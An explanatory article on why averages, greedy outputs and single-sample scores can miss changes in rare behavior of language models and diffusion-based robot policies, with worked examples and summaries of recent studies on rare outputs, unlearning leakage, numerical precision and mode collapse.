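# Why averages and single outputs can miss changes in a model's rare behavior

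## What is a rare mode of behavior, and what is a point estimate?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output in a given situation. The term comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, where the outputs are movements, but it also applies to language models, where the situation is the text so far and the outputs are possible continuations. Both kinds of model have a range of possible responses to a situation, some likely and some very unlikely, and a user sees one sampled response at a time.

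Tests usually report a single result, such as an average score or the most likely output. These results can miss side effects when someone modifies a model by training it further or adjusting its internals while it runs. For example, if a bad behavior goes from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 20 in 10,000, a score that counts good outputs falls by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### How a language model produces text

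A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

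Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the output's tokens. The output distribution is the collection of these products for every possible output, given one fixed prompt. Nobody can write it out in full. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that the number of possible sequences soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so in practice one learns about the distribution by sampling from it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that computing the probability of a single known output takes one pass through the model. But one cannot compute the total probability of every wording that would count as, say, working instructions for making chlorine gas.

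There are two basic ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how spread out the draws are. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Take a made-up case with three candidate tokens, one of them rare:

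| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | about 1 in 820,000 |
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 73% | 24% | about 1 in 41 |

Halving the temperature makes token C about 800 times rarer. So a tester who lowers the temperature to reduce noise measures a different distribution from the one users get at temperature 1, and the difference is largest for the rarest outputs.

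Many recent models also write a hidden draft before the visible answer. The setting vendors call thinking level controls how long this draft can be, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) explains, and is separate from temperature. The draft is also made of tokens, so two runs on the same prompt can follow different reasoning and reach different answers.

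### How a diffusion policy produces movement

A simple way to train a robot from human demonstrations is regression, in which a network learns to predict the person's action from what the camera saw. This network gives one action per observation, while a diffusion policy gives a distribution over actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced diffusion policies for robots that act on camera images, borrowing the method from image generators.

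In training, the researchers take a sequence of actions from a demonstration, add random noise to it, and train a network to predict the noise they added. To act, the robot's software runs this backwards. It starts with a sequence of pure noise, $A^K$, and cleans it up over $K$ rounds:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $O$ is what the robot currently observes, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ set the step sizes. After the final round, $A^0$ is a sequence of movements the robot can use. The robot carries out part of it (eight steps worked best on most of the tasks that Chi and colleagues tried), then observes and plans again. On a physical robot, Chi and colleagues used a faster sampler to cut the rounds from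 100 in training to 10 in use, which reduced planning time to a tenth of a second. In its usual form, this sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines which movements come out.

Their standard example is a task called Push-T, in which the robot slides a T-shaped block onto a target. From some positions, the robot's pusher can go around the block on the left or the right, and both work. The trained policy chose each side about equally often and kept to one side within a run. Robotics researchers still choose diffusion for this reason. *GR-VIP* (2026), which generates velocity commands for a robot, cites diffusion's capacity to capture several valid behaviors in the demonstrations. However, researchers disagree about how often trained policies have distinct alternatives.

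### Modes, rare modes and point estimates

Left and right in Push-T are two modes. A mode here is a cluster of similar actions or outputs that together form one recognizable way of responding. For a language model, refusing a request is one mode and complying is another. Each covers a huge number of wordings, and no single wording needs to have much probability. A distribution with several modes is called multimodal, though elsewhere in AI that word often describes models that combine text with images. Someone or something has to decide where one mode ends and the next begins. For text, this is usually a judge, which is a classifier or a second language model that reads each output and marks whether it shows the behavior in question.

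A rare mode of behavior is one with a small share of the probability, from a few percent down to one in a million or less. Jones and colleagues found that many of their test prompts had a small but nonzero chance, often under 1%, of producing the behavior they were looking for, even when the model refused on most draws. They argue that rare modes matter because deployed models answer billions of prompts a day, while evaluation sets hold only hundreds or thousands. At a billion responses a day, a one-in-a-million mode would appear about a thousand times daily.

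A point estimate is one value that stands for a whole distribution. Four are in common use for comparing a model before and after a change:

- The distance between mean actions. The tester shows both robot policies the same observation, averages the actions that each produces, and measures how far apart the averages are.
- The greedy output before and after. If the text is the same, or a judge gives it the same mark, the tester records no change.
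- The average benchmark score, typically from one output per prompt, marked and then averaged over all prompts.
- The success rate, the usual measure in robotics. Chi and colleagues report it for most of their tasks, averaged over 50 starting positions, three separately trained copies of the network and the last ten saved versions of each copy, which makes 1,500 runs behind a single number. (A bug in their code cut the starting positions to 22 on one group of tasks.) For simulated Push-T they measure how much of the target the block covers, and that figure takes no account of which side the pusher went around.

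### What can change, and where rarity comes from

Suppose a Push-T policy goes left in 60% of runs, goes right in 39.9%, and jams its pusher against the block in the remaining 0.1%. These percentages are invented, but they help distinguish three effects that further training could have.

The main mode may move. For example, the policy may still go left most of the time, but two centimeters further out. Nearly every run is then different, so almost any measurement of the path will detect the change.

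The shares of existing modes may change. For example, left may drop to 45% of runs while right rises to 54.9%, or jamming may go from one run in a thousand to one in fifty. Each run still looks like something the old policy could have done, so it takes many runs to see the change.

Or a new rare mode may appear, for instance a run in which the robot knocks the block off the table, which the old policy never did. For language models the line between a new mode and a growing one is blurry. The formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token at least a sliver, so strictly speaking almost nothing is new. A behavior may go from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, and for any practical purpose that is an appearance. (Software that discards the least likely tokens before each draw does create true zeros.)

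A behavior can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because few samples from any given prompt show it. A test designed for one kind of rarity can miss the other.

Two hypothetical language models each misbehave in one response out of 10,000 overall. In model A, one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behavior every time and no other prompt ever does. In model B, every prompt triggers it with probability 1 in 10,000. A tester who samples one response to each of 1,000 different prompts has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the misbehavior in each model. Under greedy decoding, the chance is still about 9.5% for model A but zero for model B, as long as B's most likely tokens lead to an ordinary answer. If the tester instead samples 1,000 responses to a single prompt, the chance is about 9.5% for model B but only 1 in 10,000 for model A, because the tester would have to pick a prompt that triggers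 the behavior.

Research on rare outputs estimates probabilities either across prompts or across sampled responses to a single query. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses greedy decoding and estimates how often prompts drawn from a specified distribution produce a particular next token. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate how likely a prompt is to set off an extremely long or repetitive response. They also decode greedily, which suits their purpose because only the prompt then varies. Their results changed substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the query and estimates the chance that a sampled response is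 harmful, down to around 1 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues keep both sources in view by giving each prompt its own elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output to that prompt shows the behavior. If the prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ arrive in deployment and each gets one response, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

A few prompts with high $p$ can push this close to one, and so can a great many prompts with tiny $p$. Over a million queries, models A and B would both produce about 100 bad responses, but one in 10,000 prompts triggers the behavior more than half the time in model A, and none do in model B. A developer could find model A's bad prompts and train against them, while model B has no particular prompts to target.

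For a robot, starting positions correspond to prompts and noise draws to samples. Chi and colleagues ran each saved network once per starting position, which is an efficient way to get a good average. But a single run can't be used to distinguish a position where the robot always fails from one where it fails one time in twenty.

### Why testers use point estimates anyway

Point estimates take little compute, since a test with one output per prompt generates a hundredth as many outputs as a test with a hundred. They are also reproducible. Anyone with the same model and settings should get the same greedy output, so if it changes after fine-tuning, the likely reason is the fine-tuning rather than chance. Point estimates are also easier to compare than distributions because they fit in a table. If a product uses greedy decoding, the greedy output is what its users get.

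Greedy decoding is the dominant setup in tests of whether language models stay safe under hostile prompts, according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They call it convenient and deterministic but unlike real chatbots, which sample. They also acknowledge that small, simple tests save expensive compute and speed up research, and that 50 examples can reveal a large enough effect. Their own figures, though, weaken the compute argument for tests that use automated attacks. One widely used attack takes 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt at its default settings. A 500-token answer takes about 500, so sampling a hundred answers at the end would add only about a fifth to the total. For an ordinary benchmark with no attack to run, sampling a hundred answers instead of one does take about a hundred times the compute.

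Scholten and colleagues found that models that seemed, from their greedy outputs, to have lost some piece of information still revealed it when sampled. Outside testers can no longer request greedy decoding for several major commercial models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's interface ignores the temperature setting, and future models will return an error if a request sets the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a similar error from the interface to GPT-5 mini.

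Comparing greedy outputs before and after a change therefore remains possible mainly for the developer and for testers who can download the model's weights. Everyone else has to sample, and if they compare one response per prompt, they are still comparing point estimates, but now some of the differences will be due to chance.

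## How can the average or the most likely output stay the same when behavior changes?

Chance is only part of the problem. Even if a tester knew every probability exactly, the mean action, the greedy output and the average score could all stay the same after a change that makes a model misbehave.

### A robot facing an obstacle

A robot is driving toward an obstacle. Write −1 for steering left around it, +1 for steering right around it, and 0 for driving straight into it. Here are four policies the robot could have:

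| Policy | Left (−1) | Straight (0) | Right (+1) | Mean action | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | never |
| Changed | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 | 1 time in 10 |
| Always straight | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | every time |
| Always left | 100% | 0 | 0 | −1 | never |

If further training turns the original policy into the changed one, the mean action stays at 0 even though the robot now crashes one time in ten. The mean would also stay at 0 if the robot crashed every time. If the robot learned to always go left, which is safe, the mean would move as far as it can.

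Looking at the most likely action may not reveal the change either. Left and right are tied in the first two policies, but the problem remains without the tie. Suppose the robot initially goes left 51% of the time and right 49%, and training changes this to 46% left, 44% right and 10% straight ahead. The mean is −0.02 and left is the most likely action both before and after training.

The original robot never takes its own mean action. Roboticists know this problem from regression, where a network learns to output the mean of the demonstrated actions because that value has the smallest average squared error. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean of a left and a right detour leads into the obstacle. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested this on a real task, using 100 demonstrations of pushing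 a block past an obstacle, half going left and half going right. A policy trained on them by regression pushed the block straight ahead. A tester who averages a policy's actions does the same calculation as a regression network.

Looking at a policy's actions at a single moment can also miss a change in its behavior. In the demonstrations that Peng and colleagues used, robots in similar positions sometimes later took different routes, even though their actions at that moment overlapped. A policy could therefore start taking one route much more often with little change in its next action, and a tester would have to compare whole paths to notice.

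### How far a new mode moves the mean

Suppose training moves a share $e$ of the probability to a new mode and scales down everything the old policy did by the same proportion. If $P$ is the old policy's distribution and $N$ is the distribution within the new mode, the new policy is the mixture

$$Q = (1-e)P + eN$$

and the mean moves by

$$\mu_Q - \mu_P = e\,(\mu_N - \mu_P).$$

So the mean moves by the new mode's share times the distance between the new mode's mean and the old mean. If a robot's hand ends up 20 centimeters from its usual average position in one run out of 1,000, the average position moves by 0.2 millimeters. A harmless two-centimeter shift in every run moves it a hundred times as far. In the obstacle example, the new mode is at the old mean, so the mean doesn't move, whatever the new mode's share.

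The same formula works for any average, including benchmark scores. If a model scores 80% and a new mode with a share of 0.1% always scores zero, the average falls to 79.92%. The average may not fall at all. Suppose a model starts adding a security hole to some of its programs, and a coding test checks only whether programs give the right output. If the programs with the hole give the right output as often as the others, the score stays the same.

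The most likely output follows a different rule. Let $p$ be the probability of the old policy's most likely output, and let $q$ be the probability of the new mode's most likely output once the model is in that mode. If the two modes have no outputs in common, the new mode takes over the top spot only when $eq$ exceeds $(1-e)p$, which means

$$e > \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Suppose the most likely output had a probability of 50% before the change, and the new mode always produces the same different output. The most likely output then changes only once the new mode has more than a third of the probability. The threshold can be much higher for text, because one mode covers many wordings. If the most likely harmless answer had a probability of 6% and the new harmful mode has 1,000 equally likely wordings, the most likely single text stays harmless until more than 98% of the answers are harmful.

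### Greedy text and the most probable text

Greedy decoding from a language model also may not find the most probable text, because it never goes back to check whether a different start would have led to a more probable text overall.

A model's first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, and after B there is only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and then picks one of the ten continuations, so its text has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The text that starts with B has a probability of 0.4, so at temperature 1 users would see it in 40% of samples and the greedy text in only 6%. A tester who looks only at greedy output would never see the B text.

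*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains why lowering the temperature makes this worse. Lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately, which favors tokens that lead to many unlikely texts over tokens that lead to one likely text. At temperature 0.5, the chance of the B text falls from 40% to 31%, even though it is by far the most probable text. Squaring the probability of each whole text and rescaling would instead raise its chance to 82%.

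*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with the same odds for the first token. A model asked "what is 2+2" either guesses (probability 0.6) or plans first (0.4). Guesses are right 55% of the time and planned answers 95% of the time. Greedy decoding produces a correct guess (probability 0.33), while the most probable text is a correct planned answer (0.38). Both would pass a test, but the model answers wrongly in 29% of samples. Even at temperature 0.25, it would be wrong about 26% of the time, because it would guess in 84% of samples.

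Now suppose an earlier version of this model had guessed wrong in only 5% of samples. The error rate has gone up almost sixfold, but the greedy output is the same correct guess in both versions.

An exact search for the most probable text wouldn't solve the problem. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of ways to generate text, cites machine translation research in which exact search often returned an empty text. If every token in a 100-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. An empty text consists only of the marker that ends the output, so if the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping immediately, the empty text is more probable than the sentence. For long outputs, the most probable text may be one that users almost never see.

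### How one unlikely token leads to a whole rare answer

A long harmful answer may not be extremely improbable, even if the model strongly prefers to refuse, because the model computes each token's probability from the text so far, including its own text. Once it has started to comply, complying further may be the most natural continuation.

Suppose a model starts with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with "Sure" 0.1% of the time. After "Sure", each of the next 200 tokens has a 99.9% chance of staying on the path to a harmful answer. All 200 stay on it about 82% of the time, so the full harmful answer appears about once in 1,200 samples. It is rare almost entirely because the model rarely starts with "Sure". If fine-tuning raises the chance of "Sure" from 0.1% to 2% and changes nothing else, the harmful answer becomes twenty times as common, but the greedy output is still the same refusal.

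*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a measure of what leaks over several samples, gives an example from a model trained to forget certain news articles. The researchers asked the model what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland and sampled 500 answers. The answer it was supposed to have forgotten was £45.50. In the answers that leaked it, the "4" after the pound sign had an average probability of only 0.18, but later tokens reached 0.64 and then 0.86. These averages come from only two samples, so they illustrate the effect but aren't enough to estimate its usual size.

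### Averages over prompts

An average over prompts loses just as much information, as the earlier comparison of models A and B showed. A mean rate of 0.1% over 1,000 prompts could come from a rate of 0.1% on every prompt, or from 100% on one prompt and 0% on the rest. Training could turn one pattern into the other without changing the mean.

Changes can cancel out in a similar way in real data. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a small language model on 400 questions about fictional authors, after training meant to make it forget them. With one training method, 19.0% of the greedy answers leaked the information, compared with 20.5% of the answers sampled at temperature 1. These averages are close because two larger shifts nearly canceled. The 81% of questions that didn't leak under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while the 19% that did leak under greedy decoding leaked in only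 62.4% of samples.

This compares two ways of decoding one model, rather than a model before and after training, but the arithmetic is the same. But the shifts don't always cancel. For a model retrained from scratch without the authors' data, the leak rate rose from 8.3% under greedy decoding to 16.8% under sampling. That model never saw the answers, so its leaks are presumably lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge.

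### When the greedy output changes and the distribution hardly does

The most likely output can also change when the model's behavior barely does. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the number format and the order in which the hardware adds them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can swap these two numbers, so that greedy decoding writes "butter" and the rest of the text may be completely different. A user who samples would notice nothing, because both words are still about equally likely.

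Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens. They ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and recorded the probability of every possible first token at temperature 1. They compared a reference version that used 32-bit numbers (FP32) with faster versions in two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. BF16 keeps fewer digits than FP16, so its rounding errors are about eight times larger.

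The comparison uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. The distance is 0.1 for the robot that began to crash one time in ten and 0.001 for the swap between eggs and butter.

| Version compared with FP32 | Prompts where the greedy token changed | Mean total variation distance | Largest distance on any prompt |
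|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (two setups) | 0.6% | about 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| BF16 (three setups) | 1.2–1.8% | 0.0094–0.0101 | 0.092 |
| BF16 with weights rounded to 8 bits | 4.4% | 0.036 | 0.24 |
| BF16 with extra rounding in the attention step | 7.4% | 0.071 | 0.93 |

With ordinary BF16, the greedy token changes on six to nine of the 500 prompts, although the distributions differ by only about 0.01 on average. In the FP16 and BF16 setups in the first two rows, all the changes were among the same 39 prompts, where the top token was less than 1.3 times as likely as the runner-up. Rounding is not always harmless, though. In the bottom row, it replaced nearly the whole distribution on one prompt.

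Changing the number of prompts that the software processes together can have the same effect. When Wu and Xu went from one prompt at a time to batches of 50, the greedy token changed on 1.0% of prompts. When they reran 25 prompts with identical settings, they got identical numbers every time. Anyone who compares greedy outputs before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the same number format, software and batch size for both. This doesn't rule out the error completely, because fine-tuning itself can reverse a near tie between tokens without changing much else.

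These measurements cover one model and only the first token of each answer. A longer text has more chances to hit a near tie. If each of 200 tokens had an independent 1% chance of flipping, about 87% of the texts would differ in at least one token. The study also can't rule out changes in very rare tokens. Wu and Xu drew 10,000 tokens from each setup, and with ordinary BF16 none of those tokens had changed in probability by a factor of two. But a sample of that size will almost never include a token with a one-in-a-million probability.

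A model computes token probabilities from scores called logits. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Wu and Xu also prove that the greedy token can't change as long as no difference between two logits changes by more than the top token's lead. This explains both kinds of error. In a near tie, the lead is close to zero, so almost any change can flip the token. A refusal that is 999 times as likely as "Sure" has a lead of 6.9. If the logit of "Sure" rises by 3, "Sure" becomes about twenty times as likely, but the greedy token stays the same because 3 is less than 6.9.

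### When a point estimate is a fair summary

A point estimate is fair if it describes what the system will do in use. The navigation policy of Peng and colleagues gives a probability to each way around the obstacles, but the robot always takes the most likely one, so testers can ignore the others. The same is true of a product that decodes greedily, provided the test runs on the same software as the product.

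The mean action is close to what the robot does if the policy has only one mode, both before and after the change, and the actions in that mode lie close together. A two-centimeter shift in the mean then corresponds to a two-centimeter shift in behavior. A tester can't check these conditions from the mean alone, so they have to look at individual samples first.

An average score is fair if people care about the average and the score counts the full harm of rare outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot earns $5 per successful trip, and a crash costs $10,000. If its crash rate rises from zero to 0.1%, its success rate drops by only 0.1 percentage points, but it goes from earning $5 per trip to losing about $5 per trip on average.

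A tester can also rely on a point estimate after showing that the whole distribution has changed very little. A behavior's probability can't change by more than the total variation distance, and by Wu and Xu's bound on rewards, neither can an average score on a scale from 0 to 1. The rarer the behavior, the smaller the distance needs to be. In the FP16 test, the distance averaged about 0.0012, so the average rate of anything visible in the first token changed by at most about 0.12 percentage points. That is reassuring for a behavior that occurs 5% of the time, but one that occurs once in 100,000 samples could still become a hundred times more common.

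## Do diffusion policies for robots have distinct action modes?

The robot in the obstacle example could act in several ways in the same situation. Recent tests of real diffusion policies mostly find one dominant mode instead, though researchers disagree about the cause and whether it matters.

### The original claim

Chi and colleagues distinguished two kinds of variety. In the short term, a robot may have several ways to reach an immediate goal, such as going left or right in Push-T. Over a longer period, it may do the parts of a task in different orders. They studied this second kind in a simulated kitchen, where people had demonstrated jobs such as opening a cabinet and turning a knob in any order they liked.

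They traced the variety to two sources of randomness. The starting noise places the action near one mode, and the noise added at each denoising step can still move it to another.

The evidence was weaker than the claim. The Push-T result comes from one position and the best-performing saved version of the policy. In the kitchen task, the best diffusion policy completed at least four jobs in 99% of runs, compared with 44% for the best older method, but this measure ignores the order of the jobs.

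The argument that regression averages the modes together is more solid, and it holds even if the network gets random noise as an extra input. Makabe, Kim and Matsushita (2026), in *ESP*, give a short proof. Let $f(c,z)$ be the network's output for situation $c$ and noise $z$, let $y$ be a demonstrated action, and let $\mu_c$ be the mean demonstrated action in that situation. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

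$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(c,z)-y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(c,z)-\mu_c\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|y-\mu_c\|^2$$

The network can't affect the second part. The first part is smallest when the output equals $\mu_c$ regardless of the noise, so the network learns to ignore the noise.

Makabe and colleagues also trained small networks on data with two equally likely branches and counted how many outputs landed near either one. Only 0.7% of outputs did with regression. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, moves noise toward an action along a learned velocity. With ten steps, 97.1% of its outputs landed near a branch, but with a single step only 4.2% did. Generating an action in several steps therefore makes separate modes possible, at least in a toy problem with one input number, which is far simpler than the inputs robot policies learn from.

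### Tests that found a single cluster

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow-matching policies with regression policies on 28 robotics benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks. Flow matching was clearly better only on a few tasks that need high precision, such as Tool-Hang, which involves a delicate insertion. There was no large gap between them even on Push-T, where the robot can take either of two routes.

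They then looked for modes directly in the situations where they most expected to find them: Push-T on the block's axis of symmetry, the kitchen before the first job, and Tool-Hang just before contact, where the demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. In each situation, they generated many actions from different starting noise, and the actions formed a single cluster. On Push-T, every path went to the same side.

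Next, they had the robot carry out an average. At each decision the policy generated 64 actions from different noise, and the robot used their mean. They also tried fixing the starting noise at zero, which makes the policy deterministic. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | One sampled action | Mean of 64 actions | Noise fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
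| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

If the Push-T policy had often split its actions evenly between left and right, the mean would have sent the pusher into the block, and the score should have dropped sharply. The test is much worse at detecting rare modes. Suppose the two routes pass five centimeters to either side of the block's center. An even split puts the mean at the center, but a split of 97.6% to 2.4% puts it 4.76 centimeters out, only 2.4 millimeters from the main route, and the pusher would get around the block as usual.

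Pan and colleagues also removed the variety from the training data by generating new demonstrations with a policy whose noise they fixed at zero, so that each observation had only one possible action. Flow matching's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points (78% against 58%) to 8 (72% against 64%). Because some of the lead remained, they conclude that multiple modes can't explain all of it. More than half of the lead disappeared, though they call the narrowing slight, so multiple modes in the original data may have contributed to it.

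Larger policies look similar. Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, studied two pretrained flow-matching policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and GR00T N1.5, which follow written instructions. At 300 fixed observations for each policy, a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak, matched the robot's movements closely. Saied and colleagues then trained a small add-on to predict the mean and spread of the movements, and tested it on 50 simulated household tasks:

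| Policy | Original | Predicted mean only | Sampled from predicted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 58.2% | 56.6% | 57.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 23.1% | 19.7% | 21.9% |

Each figure comes from 2,500 runs, so differences of a point or two could be chance. For GR00T, sampling from a single peak recovered about two thirds of the loss from using the mean. Much of that loss probably came from dropping the ordinary spread around the mean, rather than from ignoring a separate mode. But these results don't rule out rare modes, because the measure of fit is an average displacement, which a mode with 1% of the probability would hardly affect.

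A policy whose action distribution has a single peak at each moment can still produce several behaviors over a whole run. Starting from the same scene, the Gaussian policy moved objects in different orders in different successful runs, presumably because small random differences early on led to different situations later. Saied and colleagues also cite earlier work on another type of policy, which had a single peak at about 70% of steps and more than one at the rest in two simulated tasks, including the kitchen task.

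### Balanced demonstrations, one-sided policies

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Push-T under conditions that should have favored an even split between clockwise and counterclockwise turns. They started the block half a turn from its target, so both directions work equally well, and they paired each demonstration with its mirror image in every training batch. They then trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, and ran each policy 50 times from the same starting position.

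Each policy usually turned the block in one direction, on average in 97.6% of its runs. Eight of the ten policies did so in all 50 of their runs, and the other two accounted for all 12 exceptions among the 500 runs. The usual direction varied from seed to seed, which suggests that the task didn't favor either one.

The same thing happened in six other tasks, including two on a real humanoid robot that could use either hand. In two simulated tasks with four modes each, the standard policies left one mode unused across all test runs.

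### How training loses a mode

Diffusion training also uses squared error, so a denoising network predicts averages too. This is correct at high noise levels, where a clockwise push and a counterclockwise push look the same and the best guess at the original action is halfway between them. As the noise falls, the guess should move toward one or the other.

A simple case shows how. Suppose the only possible actions $a$ are +1 and −1, and both are equally common. The noisy version is

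$$x = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha$ rises from near 0 (almost pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The guess with the smallest average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x}{1-\bar\alpha}\right)$$

For a noisy input of $x = 0.5$, this gives 0.05 when $\bar\alpha$ is 0.01, 0.61 when it is 0.5, and almost exactly 1 when it is 0.9. Denoising therefore turns a slight initial bias toward one mode into a sample from that mode. Half of the noise draws are biased toward each mode, so a perfect denoiser keeps both.

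Zhang and colleagues confirmed this for Push-T with an analytical denoiser, which calculates the best guess from the demonstrated actions without a neural network. With the same sampling procedure as the trained policies, the denoiser turned the block in each direction about equally often. It reached 174 different demonstrated action sequences from 256 noise draws, while the trained networks reached an average of 2.6 from the same draws. The sampling procedure can therefore keep both modes, and the problem is in what the networks learned.

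Their explanation is that the swing from the average to a definite choice is hard to learn. Standard training pairs each action with random noise, so very similar noisy inputs often have opposite training targets. Robot actions have relatively few dimensions and lie close together, so this overlap persists across a wide range of noise levels. With limited data, the network learns to respond too weakly to the noise. Chance events in training also give it a small bias toward one direction. If that bias outweighs its response to the noise, almost every sampled action goes in that direction. Once the robot starts turning the block, what it observes next can reinforce the choice.

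Zhang and colleagues measured the weakness by shifting the noisy input along the line between the two modes and recording how much the guess changed. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the analytical denoiser's guess changed by 4.29, while the trained networks' guess changed by only 0.24.

### How noise assignment brings modes back

The remedy changes only how training pairs actions with noise. For each batch, the software draws as many noise samples as there are actions, then pairs them to minimize the total distance between actions and noise. Clockwise actions tend to get noise from one region and counterclockwise actions from another. The noise then carries information about which way to turn, so the network no longer has to split an ambiguous input in two. The pairing doesn't change which noise samples are in the batch, so the robot can still use ordinary random noise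 when it acts.

With this change, the response to the noise rose from 0.24 to 1.93, and the less-used direction on Push-T rose from 2.4% of runs to 35%. The table gives the results for all five tasks with two modes:

| Task | Policies of each kind | Preferred mode, standard training | Preferred mode, noise assignment | Task score, standard → noise assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 10 | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% → 95.4% |
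| Stack Blocks | 3 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 3 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% → 97.8% |
| Fruit-to-Plate (real robot) | 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% → 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (real robot) | 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% → 90% |

On Push-T, policies that nearly always turned the block one way differed in score by 0.2 percentage points from policies that often turned it both ways.

The results also depended on when noise assignment began. Zhang and colleagues started it on Push-T after 50 passes through the data. Starting it immediately kept the directions about as balanced but cut the score to 90.3%. Waiting for 100 passes maintained the score, but the policy chose its preferred direction in 77% of runs.

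### Is sparse data to blame?

Pan and colleagues explain the single clusters differently. An observation contains many numbers, and a typical dataset has only a few hundred demonstrations, so the dataset rarely includes different actions for nearly the same observation. A policy can fit such data by learning one action per observation and switching abruptly between modes as the observation changes.

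Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, using an artificial task with four equally good modes. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, they varied the number of actions recorded for each observation. With one action per observation, the policy memorized that action and used a single mode. With 100, it spread its choices evenly over all four. The policy also recovered the modes from one action per observation when the dataset was increased to 100,000 examples, by generalizing from nearby observations.

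Sparse data probably explains much of what Pan and colleagues saw, but it can't easily explain the Push-T result of Zhang and colleagues. Their analytical denoiser reached 174 action sequences, all belonging to the same observation, yet the trained networks still settled on one direction. Noise assignment helped without adding data, which supports the pairing explanation but doesn't prove that pairing is the main cause on other tasks.

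Standard training doesn't always cause collapse. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary flow-matching policy on 200 demonstrations of a simulated navigation task with four passages. In 100 runs, it used the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. On a real robot that could pick up a cup by its rim or its handle, flow matching lost most of its balance between the two grasps when they cut the demonstrations from 200 to 50, or doubled training from 400 to 800 passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues also found that their standard policies became more one-sided as training went on.

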